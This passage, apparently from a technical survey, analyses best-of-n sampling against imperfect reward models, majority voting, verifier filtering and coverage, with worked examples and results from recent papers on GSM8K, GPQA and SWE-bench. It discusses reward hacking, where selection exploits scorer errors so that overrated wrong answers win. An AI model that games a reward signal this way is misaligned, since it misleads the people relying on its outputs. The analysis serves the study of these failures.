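In October 2026, *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues) replaced the gold model with the correct answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Three small models wrote 512 answers to each of 1,319 test questions. Two reward models, the older OASST (1.4 billion parameters) and the newer Skywork (1.7 billion), ranked the answers. The table shows how many percentage points best-of-256 added to the accuracy of a single draw.

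| Model writing the answers | OASST scorer | Skywork scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | +4.2 | +23.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.5 | +15.9 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | −1.5 | +3.1 |

With OASST as the scorer, the average score of the returned answer rose with n, while accuracy peaked and then fell. Using an n smaller than 256 would have raised accuracy by at least 4.8 points for Gemma and 0.3 for Llama. Qwen was most accurate with a single draw, so selecting answers with this scorer only lowered its accuracy.

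Whether OASST helped or hurt depended on the model writing the answers. Gemma probably benefited because it made many mistakes that even a weak scorer could recognize. Qwen made fewer mistakes, so the risk of rejecting correct answers was greater. A scorer that helps one model may therefore need retesting when a stronger model replaces it.

Kwa and colleagues examined an OpenAssistant reward model based on the same 1.4-billion-parameter network as OASST and found that its scores for random strings of tokens looked light-tailed. If its errors on mathematics answers were normally distributed and independent of correctness, accuracy would rise towards 100% as n grew. The fall in accuracy suggests instead that some kinds of wrong answer systematically get high scores. Scores for random strings are a poor guide to how a reward model scores plausible solutions.

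This experiment shows that reward hacking can occur with as few as two candidates. It doesn't show how often this happens in leading systems, because the models tested are small and GSM8K is an old and easy test by 2026 standards.

### Is best-of-n the best use of an imperfect score?

Two theoretical papers appear to disagree about whether best-of-n is optimal. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves that best-of-n can be suboptimal even when n is chosen perfectly. But Sriraman and Block, mentioned earlier, prove that a well-tuned best-of-n is optimal up to a logarithmic factor.

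Huang and colleagues assume that every answer has a true numerical reward. They measure the scorer by its squared error on the reference model's ordinary answers, and they measure the result by its average true reward. Let ε be the square root of the average squared error. Leaving out constants and logarithms, they show that best-of-n falls short of a better target distribution by at most

C/n + ε√n

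C measures how much more probability the target gives to its answers than the reference model does. If the reference model is right 5% of the time and the target returns only those right answers, C is 20.

The first term shrinks as n grows, because a larger batch is more likely to contain a good answer. The second term grows because answers that the scorer badly misjudges can become up to n times as common. This can multiply the average squared error by up to n, and its square root by up to √n.

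With the best choice of n, the shortfall is proportional to ε^(2/3). Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-n can't guarantee anything better, while the best possible method achieves a shortfall proportional to ε. If ε is 0.001, the shortfalls are 0.01 and 0.001, ignoring constants. Best-of-n does worse because n has to be large enough to find good answers but small enough to limit the effect of the scorer's errors.

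Sriraman and Block instead measure the scorer by how often it misorders pairs of ordinary answers, and the result by its win rate. They show that one part of the shortfall in win rate grows with n times the share of misordered pairs, and another part shrinks as n grows. They also prove that no other method can guarantee a substantially smaller shortfall from the same information. In the rare-bonus example, the scorer misorders one pair in 1,000, so their guarantee becomes useless before n reaches 1,000.

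Both results can be true because rare, excellent answers can affect average reward much more than win rate. Suppose ordinary answers are worth between 0 and 1 point, but one answer in 1,000 is worth 100. Always returning the rare answer would give an average reward of 100 and a win rate of 99.95%, while always returning the best ordinary answer would give an average reward of 1 and a win rate of 99.9%. Huang and colleagues' proof relies on rare answers that make a large difference to average reward but, as Sriraman and Block point out, hardly affect win rate.

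The scorer's squared error and pairwise error also measure different things. Doubling every score changes the squared error but not the ranking, which is all that best-of-n uses. A scorer can also have a tiny squared error and still misorder many pairs whose true rewards are almost equal. Sriraman and Block show that neither error bounds the other in general, and that a small pairwise error does not guarantee a good average reward.

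When answers are simply right or wrong, average reward and win rate are equivalent up to a constant factor. In both analyses, a well-tuned best-of-n is then close to optimal, but too large an n leads to reward hacking under either measure.

Sriraman and Block prefer win rate as a measure when people supply only comparisons. But win rate counts a dangerous answer and a slightly clumsy one as one loss each, which is a serious weakness when some mistakes matter much more than others. Proving that best-of-n is optimal for win rate therefore does little to show that it avoids rare, harmful answers.

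### Choosing n from data

In the GSM8K experiment, switching to a better scorer helped most. Replacing OASST with Skywork turned Qwen's loss of 1.5 points into a gain of 3.1, which no choice of n could have achieved with OASST. When developers don't have a better scorer, they can limit the loss by using some true ratings to choose n.

Schweisthal and colleagues' method estimates the true quality of best-of-n using a true rating for only one ordinary answer to each prompt. The model then writes more answers to the same prompts, and the scorer ranks all the answers. The method uses these ranks to calculate, for each possible n, how much more or less often best-of-n would return each rated answer than ordinary sampling would. It weights the ratings accordingly and combines them with predicted ratings for the unrated answers.

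The simplest rule is to choose the n with the highest of these estimates. A more cautious rule is to calculate a lower confidence bound on each n's improvement over a single draw and choose the n with the highest bound, or n = 1 if no bound is above zero.

They tested both rules on Qwen with the OASST scorer, where a single draw was best. Always using 256 candidates lowered accuracy by 1.50 points. Choosing the highest estimate lowered it by 0.82 points on average and did harm in 73% of repeated trials. The cautious rule lowered it by 0.19 points and did harm in 14%.

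Caution also reduces the gains when the scorer is good. With Skywork, best-of-256 gained 3.11 points for Qwen and 23.71 for Gemma, while the cautious rule gained 2.23 and 20.57. Large values of n are hard to evaluate because best-of-n concentrates on answers that rarely appear among the rated ones. At n = 256, the weighted ratings from 3,973 prompts were only about as informative as 25 equally weighted ones.

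### Softer ways to pick a winner

Other remedies draw many candidates but don't always return the one with the highest score. Soft best-of-n picks at random but favors candidates with higher scores. It multiplies the scores by a number called the scale, and a smaller scale makes the choice more random.

Huang and colleagues propose a rule based on chi-squared divergence, which penalizes large increases in an answer's probability more heavily than KL divergence does. The program draws and scores n candidates, then sets a cutoff. Candidates below the cutoff get no weight, and each of the others gets a weight equal to its score minus the cutoff, divided by a caution setting, β. The program chooses the cutoff so that the weights average one. It then checks the candidates in turn, accepting each with a probability proportional to its weight, and returns the first one it accepts. A larger β lowers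 the cutoff and spreads the choice over more candidates.

Sriraman and Block propose a simpler rule, which draws n candidates and picks one at random from the highest-scoring 1/M. M controls how selective the rule is, so n can grow without making the rule more vulnerable to the scorer's errors. They give proofs for this method but no experiments.

To see how the rules differ in the rare-bonus example, suppose exactly one answer in a batch of 1,000 candidates has the undeserved 10-point bonus, and its true quality is average. The quality of the other answers follows the same normal distribution as before.

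| Rule | Chance of returning the overrated answer | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| Best of all 1,000 | about 100% | 0.0 |
| Soft best-of-n, scale 1 | 93% | 0.1 |
| Soft best-of-n, scale 0.5 | 12% | 0.4 |
| Chi-squared rule, β = 0.25 | 4% | 1.4 |
| Random pick from the top sixteenth | 2% | 1.9 |
| Best of 16 drawn from the batch | 2% | 1.7 |

Soft best-of-n does badly when an answer's score is far too high, because its weights grow exponentially with the score. Reducing the scale protects against the overrated answer but also gives up most of the benefit of selection. The chi-squared rule's weights grow only in proportion to how far a score exceeds the cutoff. The random pick gives every answer in the top sixteenth the same chance, however high its score. These two rules work well here because only one candidate is overrated. If overrated answers filled most of the top sixteenth, a random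 pick from it would usually return one of them.

Huang and colleagues tested their chi-squared rule with up to 8,192 candidates. On GSM8K, with Mistral 7B writing the answers and an OASST reward model scoring them, best-of-8,192 reduced accuracy by 12% relative to a single draw, while the chi-squared rule raised it by 4%. With ArmoRM, a stronger scorer, best-of-8,192 raised accuracy by 64% and the chi-squared rule raised it by 53%.

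In this comparison, they tuned β but kept n fixed at 8,192, which favored their rule wherever a smaller n would have been better. When they also tuned n, the two methods performed similarly, as their theory predicts for right-or-wrong questions. The main advantage of the chi-squared rule is that a developer can increase n without finding the point where quality starts to fall. The developer still needs some true ratings to choose a suitable β.

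### Combining several scorers

An answer that one scorer overrates may get an ordinary score from another, so combining scorers can cancel some of their errors. In their 2026 work on soft best-of-n, Wang and colleagues describe a way to set each scorer's weight. They take a small set of prompts with checkable answers, draw several candidates for each, and rate every candidate with every scorer. All the weights start at one. The program then adjusts them repeatedly to make the combined score more likely to select correct candidates, with an optional penalty to stop the weights from growing too large. A scorer that tends to give wrong answers higher scores can end up with a negative weight, so that its high scores count against a candidate.

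In tests on questions about images and on mathematics problems, the method reportedly made selection more robust to reward hacking while preserving performance. The weights are only as reliable as the small set of checked prompts and may not suit other kinds of prompts.

Adding scorers helps much less when they make the same mistakes. Wang and colleagues analyze a simple case in which all scorers are equally accurate and every pair has the same correlation, η, between their errors. In that case m scorers are worth

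m / (1 + η(m − 1))

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, ten scorers are worth 1.8 independent ones, and no number of scorers is worth more than two. Reward models trained on the same preference data, or built from the same language model, are likely to share many errors, so two scorers with different origins may be more useful than ten similar ones.

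## When does majority voting correct errors, and when does it reinforce them?

Majority voting picks the answer the model gives most often, so it corrects errors when that answer is right and reinforces them when it is wrong. It uses no reward model, so there is no score to exploit.

Self-consistency samples several chains of reasoning and counts the final answer of each as a vote. Wang and colleagues used a parser to extract the answers, for example by taking the number after the words "The answer is". "Majority" is a loose term, because the winning answer needs more votes than any other but not more than half of the total.

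### What the vote converges on

Each chain is a separate draw from the same model, so as the number of chains grows, each answer's share of the votes approaches its probability. *Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) proves that the vote converges on the most probable final answer, where an answer's probability is the sum over all the chains that lead to it. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) gives a bound on how fast this happens. If there are m possible answers and the most probable one leads the runner-up by γ, a vote of K chains returns it with probability at least

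1 − (m − 1) × e^(−Kγ²/2)

Halving the lead quadruples the number of votes needed for the same guarantee.

The right answer can win the vote even if its probability is well under one half. Suppose a model is right 30% of the time and spreads its errors evenly over seven wrong answers, at 10% each. A single draw is usually wrong, but by the bound, a vote of 300 samples is right at least 98% of the time. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) notes that open-ended reasoning problems suit voting because wrong derivations can end in many different values. On a four-option question, errors can spread over only three wrong answers.

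In the example of answers A, B and C, the wrong answer A has a probability of 70%. With nine votes, A wins an outright majority 90% of the time. If the most common answer wins and ties are broken at random, voting returns A 93% of the time and B 7%. It returns the right answer, C, less than 0.1% of the time, compared with 5% for a single draw. Best-of-16 with an accurate scorer returned C 56% of the time from the same model. As *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (2025) explains, best-of-n can benefit from any chance of a right answer, while voting needs the right answer to be the most likely one. Making a model's answers more varied can therefore help best-of-n and hurt voting.

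As votes are added, accuracy over a whole benchmark approaches the share of questions on which the right answer is the model's most common one, but it may not do so steadily. *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* (2026) discusses how a mixture of easy and hard questions can make accuracy rise and then fall. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on half of a test's yes-or-no questions and 45% of the time on the rest. Accuracy rises from 67.5% with a single answer to 69.9% with five votes, because results on the easy questions improve quickly. Results on the hard ones get worse more slowly, so overall accuracy then falls to about 58% with 101 votes and eventually toward 50%. Such falls seem to be uncommon in practice. *Best-of-∞* (2025), which tested OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B on four datasets, reports that accuracy generally rises with the number of votes, with a few exceptions.

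### What happens to the explanation

Majority voting counts only final answers, but readers often want an explanation too. A program that publishes one has to take it from a chain that reached the winning answer. In the A, B, C example, readers would usually see an argument that misreads the question, rarely the sound method behind B, and almost never the correct solution.

If the program picks at random among the chains that reached the winning answer, voting changes the probability of every chain with the same answer by the same factor. With nine votes, each chain that ends in A becomes 1.3 times as likely to appear, and each chain that ends in C about 1/66 as likely. Voting therefore does not improve the reasoning behind a given answer. If one in five of the chains that reach the right number do so through a mistake, one in five of the published explanations for that number will contain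 a mistake.

The KL divergence from the reference model is 0.17 nats in this case, and it can't exceed 0.36 however many votes the program takes. Best-of-4 moved the same model's output by 0.46 nats. Voting can therefore remove nearly every correct answer while staying close to the reference model. Readers can't tell that three in ten chains gave a different answer unless the publisher includes the vote count.

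### Gains on early models

Voting produced large gains on the models of 2022. Wang and colleagues found that, compared with greedy decoding, it raised PaLM's score by almost 18 points on GSM8K and from 35.8% to 48.3% on AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems. On AQuA, voting helped even though most single answers were wrong.

Weaker models gained less from majority voting. On GSM8K, voting raised the accuracy of the 137-billion-parameter LaMDA from 17.1% to 27.7%, but that of the 20-billion-parameter UL2 only from 4.1% to 7.3%. On a task that required joining the last letters of four words, UL2 scored zero with or without voting. Wang and colleagues concluded that the gains grow with model size, which held as long as larger models still made many scattered errors.

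### Questions on which voting backfires

Majority voting can raise average accuracy while lowering accuracy on some questions. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, measured those losses on GPQA Diamond, a version of the GPQA science test with 198 four-option questions. Two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, answered each question 64 times at a temperature of 0.7. For each question, Bahuguna compared the expected accuracy of a 64-vote majority with that of a single answer.

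| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions on which voting lowered accuracy | 56.6% | 65.7% |
| Average accuracy, single answer | 0.342 | 0.273 |
| Average accuracy, 64 votes | 0.369 | 0.313 |
| Largest loss on one question | 47 points | 46 points |
| Largest gain on one question | 66 points | 70 points |

Voting lowered accuracy on most questions but raised the average, because the gains were larger than the losses. A question that the model gets right 15% of the time can lose at most 15 points, while one that it gets right 70% of the time can gain 30. Suppose a test has six questions of the first kind and four of the second. With enough votes, accuracy falls to zero on the first six and rises to 100% on the other four. Average accuracy rises from 37% to 40%, although the model does worse on 60% of the questions.

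The 56.6% figure can therefore sound worse than it is. Someone who asks one of these questions at random is slightly more likely to get the right answer with voting, because voting mostly hurts on questions the model usually got wrong anyway. The losses matter more when many people ask the same question. Without voting, some of them would see the right answer, but with voting nearly all of them see the same wrong one.

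Bahuguna chose the hypotheses using 47 of the questions and tested them on the other 151. Voting lowered accuracy on 60.3% of those 151 questions for Qwen and 65.6% for Llama, and Qwen's average accuracy across them didn't rise. Voting lowered accuracy most often on chemistry questions, about two thirds of them for each model. Llama's single answers were barely more accurate than the 25% expected from guessing, so the Qwen results are stronger evidence.

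Voting can also fail because there are too few votes. In *When Self-Consistency Hurts*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested models of one billion parameters or fewer on school and competition mathematics. Voting among five sampled answers replaced a correct greedy answer with a wrong one on 3% to 10.5% of problems, and a wrong one with a correct one on 4% to 12.5%. It raised overall accuracy in seven of eight comparisons and lowered it by three points in the other. In 80% to 90% of the harmful cases, the winning answer had at most two of the five votes. More votes would fix some of these errors, but not errors on questions where the model's most likely answer is wrong.

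### Why agreement and confidence did not show when to vote

Voting would be safer if an easily computed signal showed which questions it would hurt. If a perfect rule had picked the best number of votes for each question, from 1 to 64, Bahuguna's models would have scored 0.486 and 0.440. Those scores are several points too high because the same samples determined both the number of votes and the score. Even so, choosing the number of votes for each question could still improve on always using 64.

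Bahuguna first used agreement between answers to decide when to stop sampling. The program drew eight answers and returned the most common one if at least six matched. Otherwise it took a full vote of 64. This used roughly a third fewer samples but left accuracy almost unchanged, at 0.368 for Qwen and 0.312 for Llama. A large improvement was unlikely, because when six of eight answers match, a larger vote will usually return the same answer.

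High agreement was also a poor sign that the answer was right:

| Share of draws that gave the top answer | Qwen's top answer correct | Llama's top answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| 25% to 50% | 33.9% | 30.4% |
| 50% to 75% | 27.7% | 33.3% |
| 75% or more | 52.5% | 28.6% |

Each figure is based on 35 to 84 questions, so small differences between them mean little. But even Qwen's most consistent answers were wrong nearly half the time.

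The second signal was entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Bahuguna averaged it over each chain, and it failed because only one of the chain's about 600 tokens was the answer. The average mostly reflected how predictable the surrounding prose was.

Measuring confidence at the answer itself didn't solve the problem. In chains that disagreed with the majority, the model typically favored its chosen letter over the next-best option by odds of hundreds of millions to one. The preceding reasoning has apparently settled the choice by the time the model reaches the answer token. Across different questions, 82% of correct answers had a very large margin, compared with 76% of wrong ones. But a voting rule needs to compare answers to the same question, and Bahuguna found no detectable difference among those.

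In an earlier version of the paper, Bahuguna attributed all these failures to confidence not tracking correctness, but has since withdrawn that explanation and leaves the failure of agreement as an open problem.

### How reasoning changes the errors

Bahuguna tried to include reasoning models but couldn't afford their long outputs. Althoubi's *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (September 2026) isolated the effect of reasoning by switching the reasoning mode on and off in two Qwen3 models, with 8 and 32 billion parameters, while keeping everything else about each model the same. The models answered 1,171 questions from five benchmarks eight times each.

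Althoubi measured how often two wrong answers to the same question matched. Reasoning raised this rate for both models on all five benchmarks. For the larger model, it rose from 30% to 49% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and from 61% to 74% on GPQA Diamond. This comparison could be misleading, because a model that reasons gets fewer questions wrong, and the ones it still misses may be unusual. But the rate also rose when the comparison was limited to questions that the model got wrong at least twice with reasoning and at least twice without it. This was true in all nine comparisons that had enough such questions to test.

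Reasoning made the models' errors more concentrated, and so harder to outvote. But this matters when fewer than half of the answers to a question are correct, and reasoning cut the share of such questions from 37% to 14% on average. The two effects roughly cancelled. On MATH-500, voting closed about a quarter of the gap to a perfect score with or without reasoning.

Althoubi offers this concentration of errors as the missing explanation for Bahuguna's result. It can't be the whole explanation, because neither of Bahuguna's models was a reasoning model and their wrong answers still agreed.

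### Weighting and filtering the votes

Althoubi also tested whether giving confident chains more weight in the vote would help. Seven weighting methods, eight models and five benchmarks gave 280 combinations, and none significantly beat a plain count after correction for the number of tests. Five looked significant before that correction, fewer than the 14 expected by chance. Weighted and plain votes picked the same answer 98.5% of the time. These results are for eight votes per question and don't cover methods that discard chains before the count.

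Several methods that filter reasoning chains by confidence have done better than ordinary voting. *Deep Think with Confidence* (2025) keeps only the most confident chains and stops sampling once they agree. With OpenAI's 120-billion-parameter open model on AIME 2025, a mathematics contest, keeping the top 10% of chains used 85% fewer tokens than ordinary voting and scored 97.9% rather than 97.1%. In several other pairings of model and contest, the method did not match ordinary voting's accuracy with fewer tokens. *Believe Your Model* (2026) reports that filtering by confidence raised average accuracy on five benchmarks from 74.8% to 76.6%.

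Weighting can help too when there are more chains. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) drew up to 256 chains per question and ranked them by the model's certainty near the end. Weighting votes by this rank was the most accurate of four voting methods in all nine tests with Qwen models and a small Gemma model, but results for two other models were mixed. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) cuts a chain short, regenerates the rest and gives its vote more weight if the answer stays the same. One version raised accuracy on AIME 2025 from 56.9% to 61.6%, but it was no better than plain voting on another contest, HMMT February 2026.

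Confidence can therefore improve a vote in some settings, mostly with many chains, but often its main benefit is reducing computation. A plain count is still hard to beat. *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling* (2025) found that plain counting outperformed best-of-n and several more complicated methods in tests on mathematics and science questions.

No voting rule can recover a right answer that the model never wrote. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) had three open reasoning models answer 150 competition problems 16 times each. The majority was right 78.4% of the time, and at least one of the 16 answers was right 87.7% of the time. When the majority was wrong, the right answer was present in only 43% of cases. Sampling eight more reasoning chains from the same model rarely changed the result, because they usually matched the majority answer or failed to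 agree on an alternative. Having the model write and run programs corrected more errors, which suggests that solving the problem by a different method helps more than adding votes.

### Tests on frontier models

The 56.6% and 65.7% from Bahuguna's small models don't carry over to stronger models, though the arithmetic of voting is the same. Stronger models are right more often, so voting has fewer errors to correct and fewer chances to do harm. Tests on commercial models have mostly found that voting has very small effects.

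Loo (2025), in *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, found that 15 samples raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on MATH-500 from 98% to 99.6%, at about 15 times the cost. That removed four fifths of the remaining errors, so the gain was small mainly because the test was too easy. A smaller Gemini model gained 0.4 points from 20 samples on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several documents. Loo argues that extra samples can add noise, citing a slight fall in the smaller model's mathematics score beyond 15 samples. With only 250 questions, the fall could easily be due to chance.

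Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, tested majority votes over five answers on the US law school admission test and found no meaningful effect. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were already right on about 98% or 99% of the questions. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) used a harder task, understanding legal documents. In one test, voting over three answers raised Claude Sonnet 5's score from 82.5% to 82.9%, a difference that could be due to chance. Gemini 3.5 Flash answered each of the 30 items in that test the same way all twelve times, so voting couldn't change its answers.

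Taking more votes doesn't help when a model repeats the same error, and such errors don't seem to disappear as models grow. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) compared Qwen and Llama models of up to 72 billion parameters. The larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many or slightly more errors that stayed the same.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) examined how far to trust high agreement among a model's answers. In 77% of cases on GPQA Diamond, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers matched, and the shared answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. In a smaller check of 48 questions with ten samples each, Claude Opus 4.7 reached that level of agreement on 88% of questions and was wrong on 36% of those. Some agreement came from the order of the options. When Ding shuffled them, GPT-4.1 mini's majority accuracy fell from 50% to 29%, although the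 sample was small. Agreement was more useful for saving computation, since stopping once a consensus had formed used 60% fewer samples with no increase in errors.

Agreement is more informative on questions that models usually get right. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, put finance questions to GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. They mostly reworded or rearranged each question instead of repeating it, so their results are only indirect evidence about voting. About 6% of highly consistent answers were wrong, compared with 34% of the others. Keeping only the highly consistent answers would lower the error rate by a third, but 60% of the errors would remain because about nine in ten answers were highly consistent.

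None of these tests used the strongest models of late 2026, and several used questions too easy to show much gain. The results suggest that voting helps little on questions a frontier model already answers reliably. Its value on problems at the limit of such a model's ability is still uncertain.

### Voting across different models

Voting across several models can correct errors that one model would repeat. If each model casts the same number of votes, the result converges on the answer with the highest average probability across them. Suppose three models each give the right answer 40% of the time and a particular wrong answer 50% of the time, but the wrong answer is different for each model. Voting with any one model would converge on that model's wrong answer. Across all three, the right answer averages 40% and each wrong answer about 17%, so the right answer wins. If all three favored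 the same wrong answer, it would average 50% and win instead.

Real models often share their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that when two models are both wrong, they choose the same wrong answer more often if they are more accurate or come from the same company. The company effect was about two percentage points on one large collection of benchmarks, so using models from different companies does little to prevent shared errors. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 shared consistent errors 3.5 times as often as they would if their mistakes were independent.

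In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. On average, 87% of the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option. The paper attributes the vote's lower accuracy to these shared errors, but giving weaker models the same vote as the best one probably also contributed.

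*State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) analyzes 174,384 votes by 28 models on yes-or-no screening tasks. In its theoretical model, shared errors set a minimum error rate for the majority, however many members vote. Li and Hai fitted the correlations on half of the items and predicted the committees' losses on the other half. Their predictions explained 96.7% of the variation, compared with 84.0% for predictions that assumed independent errors.

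Closely related models can dominate a vote. Five models whose errors have a correlation of 0.9 cast five votes, but by the formula for correlated scorers they carry only about as much information as 1.1 independent models. *Hidden Clones* (2026), which studies models that answer questions about images, proposes giving each family of models a single vote. This helps when families differ in size and each family is usually right.

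Even a well-chosen group of models is only worth using if it is more accurate than its best member. Ma and Zhang let a second model override the first when enough of the second model's eight answers agreed on something else. This improved some weaker models, but they did not show that any pair beat the stronger model voting alone. When the weakest of the three models was paired with either of the others, the stronger model's eight votes alone were more accurate than the pair, and using them avoided generating the weaker model's sixteen answers.

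### Open-ended text

To vote on essays, a program needs a measure of how well two texts agree. Minimum Bayes risk decoding, a method long used in machine translation, uses one to compare every candidate with all the others, and returns the candidate with the highest average similarity:

score(y) = average of similarity(y, y′) over all candidates y′

Choosing the answer with the highest average similarity to all candidates is the same as majority voting if similarity is 1 for identical answers and 0 for all others. With partial similarity, the most common answer can lose. Suppose 40% of candidates make claim A, 35% make claim B and 25% make claim C. If B and C are 80% similar and neither resembles A, then A scores 0.40, B scores 0.55 and C scores 0.53. B wins because the candidates that make claim C add 0.20 to its score. The result depends heavily on the similarity measure. One based on shared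 words could treat "the drug is safe" and "the drug is not safe" as near-duplicates.

Universal self-consistency replaces the formula with a language model that reads all the candidates and picks the one most consistent with the rest. Loo's tests similarly used a second model to choose the most consistent answer. This works for summaries and essays as well as numbers, but the second model can make mistakes, such as favoring a well-written candidate over a typical one.

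Both methods favor drafts that resemble the model's other drafts. This can remove anything that appears in only one draft, whether it is an invented detail, a correct one or an original idea. If most drafts make the same false claim, the selected text probably will too.

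## How much does checking answers gain, and which errors pass the check?

Checking can turn an answer that a model rarely writes into the one readers usually see. The gain depends on how often the model writes a correct answer and how many wrong answers the verifier accepts.

### The distribution of accepted text

Let p(y) be the reference model's probability of writing text y, and let a(y) be the chance that the verifier accepts it. A program that keeps drawing until the verifier accepts a candidate returns y with probability

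q(y) = p(y) × a(y) / acceptance rate

The acceptance rate is the share of draws that the verifier accepts, which equals the sum of p(y) × a(y) over all texts. If it is 5%, the program needs 20 draws on average to get one accepted text, and filtering can make a text at most 20 times as likely.

A proof checker or a well-built test suite gives the same text the same verdict every time, so a(y) is either 0 or 1. Filtering removes the rejected texts and leaves the accepted ones in the same proportions to one another. If the model wrote one accepted program three times as often as another, readers will still see it three times as often. Best-of-n sampling, by contrast, shifts more probability toward the highest-scoring texts as n grows.

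In the example of answers A, B and C, suppose a verifier always accepts the right answer, C, and accepts 2% of wrong ones:

| Answer | Share of draws | Chance of acceptance | Share of accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (wrong) | 70% | 2% | 20.3% |
| B (wrong, but better) | 25% | 2% | 7.2% |
| C (right) | 5% | 100% | 72.5% |

The verifier accepts 6.9% of draws. Ten draws produce at least one accepted answer 51% of the time, and a hundred draws do 99.9% of the time. An accepted answer is right 72% of the time, however many draws it took.

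With a limit of ten draws, the program returns the right answer 37% of the time, a wrong one 14% of the time and nothing 49% of the time. Much of the value of filtering here comes from being able to return nothing. Best-of-10 with a perfect scorer would return the right answer slightly more often, 40% of the time, but a wrong one the other 60%.

The same calculation is simpler in odds:

odds that an accepted answer is right = odds that a draw is right × (share of right answers accepted / share of wrong answers accepted)

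In the example, the odds start at 1 to 19, and the verifier multiplies them by 50, which makes them 50 to 19. The next table shows how strict a verifier has to be if it accepts every right answer. Each entry is the share of accepted answers that are right.

| Wrong answers accepted | Model right once in 200 draws | Once in 20 | Once in 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 34% | 91% |
| 2% | 20% | 72% | 98% |
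| 0.5% | 50% | 91% | 99.5% |
| 0.1% | 83% | 98% | 99.9% |
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A verifier that is good enough for easy questions can therefore be nearly useless for hard ones. *Test-Time Self-Play* (2026), a study of how to generate better candidate programs, includes tests with artificial verifiers that reject about 25%, 50% or 75% of wrong programs. Even if the strictest verifier accepted every right answer in the A, B, C example, only 17% of the answers it accepted would be right.

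Rejecting right answers usually does less harm than accepting wrong ones because, as Stroebl and colleagues point out, a program can keep sampling until a right answer passes. If the verifier never accepts a wrong answer, rejecting right ones only adds time. Otherwise, it also lowers accuracy. If the verifier in the example rejected half of the right answers, the share of accepted answers that are right would fall from 72% to 57%.

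An average error rate also doesn't show which mistakes get through. Suppose the verifier still accepts 2% of B answers but accepts 20% of A answers, because it is prone to the same misreading that produces A. It then rejects 85% of all wrong answers, but 72% of the answers it accepts are A. The errors most likely to reach readers are those that the model makes often and the verifier rarely recognizes.

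If a second, independent check also accepted 2% of wrong answers, only 0.04% of them would pass both checks. In the original example, the share of accepted answers that are right would rise from 72% to 99%. As with combined scorers, the benefit is smaller when the checks make the same errors.

### Coverage and selection

Much of the enthusiasm for repeated sampling came from *Large Language Monkeys* (2024). Brown, Juravsky and colleagues gave the open model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct up to 250 independent attempts at each problem in SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues from GitHub. The share of problems solved by at least one attempt rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250, while the best single-attempt system of the time solved 43%.

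Repeated sampling could also save money. Five attempts per issue with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of issues for about $11 in total. With the same supporting software, single attempts by GPT-4o solved 24.0% for $39, and single attempts by Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51. All these models are now old, but the comparison shows that a cheap model with a good check can compete with a more expensive one.

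To estimate coverage, Brown and colleagues generated N candidates for each problem, counted the c correct ones, and calculated the chance that k candidates picked from the N would include at least one of them:

pass@k = 1 − (N − c choose k) / (N choose k)

If 5 of 100 candidates are correct, ten random picks include at least one of them 41.6% of the time. Coverage is the average of this probability over all problems. In most of the paper's tests, coverage followed a curve of the form exp(a × k^b), with a and b fitted to the model and task. For any one problem, the chance of still having no solution falls exponentially with the number of draws. Coverage of a whole benchmark rises more slowly because the remaining problems are the ones the model solves least often.

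High coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct sample, is useful only if a selection method can find the correct samples. On 128 problems from the MATH benchmark, the coverage of Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.4% with 10,000. Brown and colleagues then selected answers by majority vote, by highest reward-model score, and by a vote weighted with those scores. Over the same range, the best accuracy among these methods rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

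Some of that coverage may also be luck, since thousands of guesses can hit an answer that a single guess would rarely reach. Brown and colleagues report that Pythia-160M, a tiny model, solved 0.27% of the MATH problems in one attempt but reached 57% coverage with 10,000. Most of those solutions probably don't rest on sound reasoning. They also read 105 chains of thought in which a stronger model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, had reached the listed answer to an easier problem from GSM8K, and judged the reasoning faulty in only six. Another three had matched a listed answer that was itself wrong.

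The 56% on SWE-bench Lite needs a different caution because it is coverage measured with the benchmark's own tests, which came with the human fix for each issue. Someone repairing a new bug has no human fix yet and may have only weaker tests for selecting a fix.

### Why later finds are less reliable

Stroebl and colleagues measured what happens when programs are selected with weaker tests than those used to judge them. HumanEval and MBPP are sets of short programming tasks. Each task comes with a few unit tests, which run a program and compare its output with the expected result. HumanEval+ and MBPP+ add many more tests to the same tasks. The experiment used the original tests as the verifier and the extended tests to determine which programs were correct, so a program that passed only the original tests counted as a false positive. Most models generated at least 200 programs for each HumanEval+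 task and 50 for each MBPP+ task.

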